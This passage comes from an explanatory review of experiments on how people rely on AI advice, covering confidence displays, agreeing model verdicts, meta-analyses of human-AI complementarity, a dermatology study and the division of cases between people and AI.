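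The four groups with AI advice did not differ significantly in recovery (p = 0.055) or in following correct advice, and no two of them differed significantly in accuracy. The recovery rates of 37.5% and 16.2% represent 30 and 13 recoveries out of 80 decisions in each group, and each group had only 20 people. These two groups also had different puzzles. One saw answers from a specialised image model and the other saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers picked puzzles for each model so that it was right on exactly six. The image model's errors may simply have been easier to correct.

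The researchers had not calibrated the image model's probabilities, but the model often spread them over several options, which at least gave participants a sign of uncertainty in its predictions.

The display did worse with questions from the US law-school admission test. In that experiment, 80 students answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six. The researchers had prompted it for its confidence in each option, and it often gave very high confidence for wrong answers.

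| | Answer only | With probabilities | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 62.5% | 55.0% | 89.2% |
| Recovery from wrong advice | 27.5% | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Correct answers | 48.5% | 47.0% | 72.5% |

Showing participants probabilities with the AI's answer, rather than the answer alone, raised recovery by 7.5 points and reduced how often they followed correct advice by the same amount. Because more of the advice was correct than incorrect, accuracy fell slightly, though differences this small could easily be due to chance. The probabilities were high for both right and wrong answers, so they gave participants little help in telling which were right.

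The explanations improved both measures, and accuracy was significantly higher with them than in any other group. They varied from question to question, and people could check them against the text. Explanations had no such advantage on the visual puzzles, where participants would have had to match a verbal explanation to a pattern of shapes.

### When an AI's sources agree

People may also see a sign of confidence where there is none. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two.

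The separate verdicts agreed on half the cars and disagreed on the other half. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time in both halves. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was correct.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: correct advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: incorrect advice followed | 62.5% | 75.0% |
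| Verdicts disagree: correct advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: incorrect advice followed | 53.8% | 53.3% |

When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed correct advice 9 points more often and incorrect advice 12.5 points more often. Their accuracy on these cars still rose by about four points, because three quarters of the advice was right. Across all the cars, discrimination fell by about one point.

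The paper suggests that people took agreement as independent confirmation. When two independent experts reach the same conclusion, each verdict supports the other, but here both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. The researchers can't confirm this explanation because they didn't vary how independent the verdicts were. Participants also got no feedback, so they could not have learned that agreement meant nothing.

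In a real system, agreement might well predict correctness. Suppose the combined verdict were right on 90% of the cars where the separate verdicts agreed and on 60% of the others (still 75% overall), and people followed the advice exactly as they did in the experiment. Showing the separate verdicts would then have raised discrimination from about 14 points to 18. The same behaviour helps people tell good advice from bad only when the cue varies with correctness.

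People also have to act on the cue, and participants responded when the two verdicts agreed but became no more cautious when they disagreed. The interface did not explain what disagreement meant, and the researchers didn't record whether people looked at the separate verdicts. In the hypothetical system, 20 of every 25 errors would occur on cars where the verdicts disagreed, and people would still follow the AI on more than half of those cars.

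## Whether people with AI advice beat the better of the two

Complementarity means that a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. As the loan example showed, switching at a uniform rate can achieve it only by luck. In the face-matching experiment, the group average stayed below Facenet's accuracy under every label.

When the AI is the more accurate of the two, a person can match it by always following it. From there, they gain a correct decision each time they keep a right answer against wrong advice, and lose one each time they refuse right advice. In a task with two possible answers:

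Final accuracy − AI's accuracy = B × RSR − A × (1 − RAIR)

Here A is the share of cases where only the AI is right at first, and B is the share where only the user is. The formula assumes that users keep any answer the AI agrees with. In the 100 loan applications with an 80% accurate AI, A was 24% and B was 14%. With a 90% accurate AI and the same officer, A would be 27% and B would be 7%. The table gives the RAIR that the officer must exceed to beat each AI.

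| Officer's RSR | RAIR needed, 80% accurate AI | RAIR needed, 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 74% |
| 75% | 56% | 81% |
| 50% | 71% | 87% |

Even an officer who never gave up a right answer would have to accept 42% of the weaker AI's useful corrections to beat it. The better AI is harder to beat because it makes fewer errors for the officer to catch and gives more correct advice that the officer might reject.

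The more often an officer follows the AI, the less discrimination the officer needs to beat it. Against the 80% accurate AI, an officer with an RSR of 100% needs 42 points of discrimination, and one with an RSR of 50% needs 21.

### A hundred experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, so there were 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

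The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with AI advice − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

J corrects for small samples and is slightly below 1. The main baseline was the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. A positive g therefore means complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

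| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against the better of the two, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against people alone, all experiments | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

If participants' scores have a standard deviation of nine percentage points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of about two points and a g of −0.54 is a loss of about five. On average, people did clearly better with AI advice than alone, but relying only on the person or only on the AI, whichever was more accurate, would have produced more right answers.

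Results vary a lot around the average, and whether the people or the AI were stronger alone explains part of the variation. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

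That is plausible, but reluctance to switch to the AI's answer would produce part of the same pattern. Someone who switches in a random 30% of disagreements falls short of a more accurate AI by 70% of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. If the AI is less accurate, they fall below their own unaided accuracy by only 30% of the gap. The losses would therefore be larger where the AI was stronger, even if people judged advice equally badly everywhere. But reluctance can't explain the gains where people were stronger, such as the nine-point gain on the birds.

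Neither a displayed confidence score nor an explanation made a significant difference to the pooled results, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to give both less attention. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experiments that displayed confidence also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AIs. The analysis also combines informative scores with uninformative ones, which should have very different effects. The researchers didn't record whether participants had been told the AI's overall accuracy, so the meta-analysis can't show whether that mattered.

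The type of task did matter. When people chose among fixed options, g was −0.27, and when they created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19. The second estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two estimates was statistically significant.

### Newer evidence

The loss may have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, points out that the meta-analysis found neither an overall loss nor an overall gain when it looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. But with fewer experiments, it was also less likely to detect a real loss.

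A larger synthesis by the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) doesn't support the hopeful reading. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the gap to g = −0.20.

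AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for *AutoAnalysis*, so some of its 1,955 comparisons may be wrong. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no incorrect numbers in its sample. These checks are small, and the two AIs could make the same mistakes. The review also excluded simple predictive models and invented advice, so it provides little direct evidence about experiments like the ones on speed dating or loans.

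Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, contrary to the 2024 result. Combinations also did better relative to the better of the two when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work (p = 0.031). The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas to test in experiments. In 2024 they found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain could easily have been due to chance.

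People with AI advice sometimes do better than either people or the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's suggestions scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of people and the model working separately (0.484). People, the model, and the two together all had the help of a conventional ordering algorithm. A person can improve a suggested order by adjusting the quantity, but can only accept or reject a yes-or-no verdict.

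*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) links the size of the gain to how well each member's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In image-classification data, the gain was 2.1% for human-AI pairs whose members were most alike in this respect and 5.8% for those whose members differed most. A pair can therefore do better than its stronger member if one member's confidence is a good guide to when it should be overruled.

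### Dermatologists with an 80% accurate AI

Professionals might judge advice better than online participants do. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 223 people working in dermatology, with 15 years' experience on average. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw the AI's rating on the same slider and could change their own.

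At the start, all participants read that the AI was 80% accurate. That was about right for the cases they saw, because the researchers had made the AI wrong on five of the 24, chosen at random. Participants didn't learn which advice was right until the end.

The paper gives the doctors' accuracy as 63% before advice and 65% after it, but reports an average gain of only one percentage point. The one-point gain is correct, since the published counts show that accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. The counts also include results for each kind of advice.

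| | AI right (4,237 decisions) | AI wrong (1,115 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| Final answer correct | 70.5% | 43.9% |
| Change in correct answers | +133 | −79 |

Wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores by seven points, and right advice raised them by three. The doctors still did slightly better with the advice than without it, because the AI was right almost four times as often as it was wrong.

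The doctors stayed 14 points below the AI. In every 100 decisions, they avoided about nine of its mistakes but rejected its right answer about 23 times. RAIR was 10%, RSR was 86%, and discrimination was about −4 points. As with the hotel reviews, the high RSR reflected reluctance to switch more than good judgement, since they switched in only 11% of disagreements.

The scoring may have caused that negative figure. Küper and colleagues counted a slider position as correct only if it was clearly on the right side, and counted anything near the middle as an error. A doctor who was right could therefore lose the point by moving a little towards wrong advice, while a doctor who was clearly wrong had to cross the whole middle to gain one. The doctors relied slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice when reliance was measured by how far they moved the slider towards the advice, but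 they made little distinction between the two on either measure.

Every doctor read the 80% figure, so the experiment can't show what effect it had. It does show that people can read a true figure well above their own accuracy and still hardly change their answers. In the share-price experiment, people who read the same figure switched to the AI's answer in 36% of disagreements. The doctors may have thought they were at least 80% accurate themselves, but nobody asked them. Doctors with more than five years' experience relied on the AI less than their colleagues did, although their first answers were hardly more accurate (64.1% against 63.5%).

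### Giving each case to whoever is better at it

A system can also divide the cases in advance, so that people don't have to choose when to follow the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out how to do this and tested the result in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*; the numbers below are from their August 2026 revision. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had calibrated its estimates. Participants could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

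Call the AI's estimate x. If the AI decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above 50% and false otherwise, so:

Accuracy if the AI decides = max(x, 1 − x)

Accuracy if a person decides after seeing x = V(x)

The AI should decide whenever the first number is larger, and a person should decide otherwise. The first number follows from calibration, but the second has to be measured. That measurement reflects all the ways people respond to the estimate, including overconfidence and laziness, so it doesn't require a theory of either.

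In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's estimate for every one. They were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the AI alone (73.3%). But three points on the measured curve show that people and the AI did well on different cases.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
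| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI when it was unsure, but they would have done better to copy it when it was confident, which means they responded too little to its estimates. The best policy was to let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to leave the other cases to people.

The calculation assumes that people who see an estimate of, say, 57% will be equally accurate whichever other cases the system sends them. That assumption could fail if people worked differently once they received only hard cases. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second stage with about 2,000 new people, who each judged statements under five arrangements. The measured accuracies were all within 1.6 points of the predictions.

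| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate on every case | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, without estimates | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, with estimates | 74.9% |

(The fifth arrangement, in which people saw only one of three estimates, did as well as showing them the exact one.)

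The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and people with estimates on every case by 2.6, which is a small amount of complementarity. Almost all of the gain came from dividing the cases. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain ones added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and an uncertain estimate doesn't give a person much to use. The researchers calculated that a statistical model using both the AI's estimates and people's own would have reached only 75.3%, so there was little left to gain from a cleverer combination.

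People also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. The researchers' model suggests that this only slightly affected the quality of people's own judgement. Overconfidence mattered more. People were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false. In the model, correcting their overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their tendency to discount the AI would have added only 0.1.

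Agarwal and other colleagues had found the opposite among radiologists in 2023, who gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. They suggest that professionals may know their own ability and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. If so, an accuracy figure addresses the professionals' mistake more directly, because it describes the AI. The dermatologists responded only slightly to their 80% figure, which is not encouraging, though nobody measured whether they distrusted the AI or overrated themselves.

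### How far more reliance can go

If the dermatologists had switched to the AI's answer more often without getting better at choosing when, each ten-point increase in their switching rate would have added about 1.5 correct decisions in 100. Following the AI every time would have brought them to its 79% accuracy. An accuracy figure that persuaded them to do this would have raised their accuracy by far more than the one point they gained, but not above 79%.

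The fact-checkers had much less to gain from relying on the AI more. With an estimate on every case, they were one point less accurate than the AI, so always following it would have raised their accuracy by one point. Dividing the cases raised accuracy above the AI's because the division used the AI's confidence in each case and didn't depend on people responding correctly to that confidence.

Relying more on the AI reduces accuracy when people with its advice already do better than the AI alone. People with advice were right on 90% of the bird photographs, but would have been right on only 73% if they had followed the AI every time.

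The AI's accuracy isn't always the right standard, either. Küper and colleagues note that doctors must make the final decision for ethical and legal reasons. Where that holds, the useful comparison is with the doctor alone. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person who catches rare but very serious errors may be worth keeping, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. In such settings, telling people the AI's accuracy is valuable if it brings them closer to the AI's level, even if they never pass it.

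People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaced GPT-4o and people responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. The AI alone would be right on 86.4% of statements. Dividing the statements between people and the AI in the best way would add 0.4 points, with people deciding about one in seven. If people saw the AI's estimate and made every decision themselves, they would be right on 83.0%, more than three points below the AI alone. These figures are projections, and the highest possible accuracy is uncertain because some of the database's answers are wrong. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, 12 came from an incorrect or ambiguous label.
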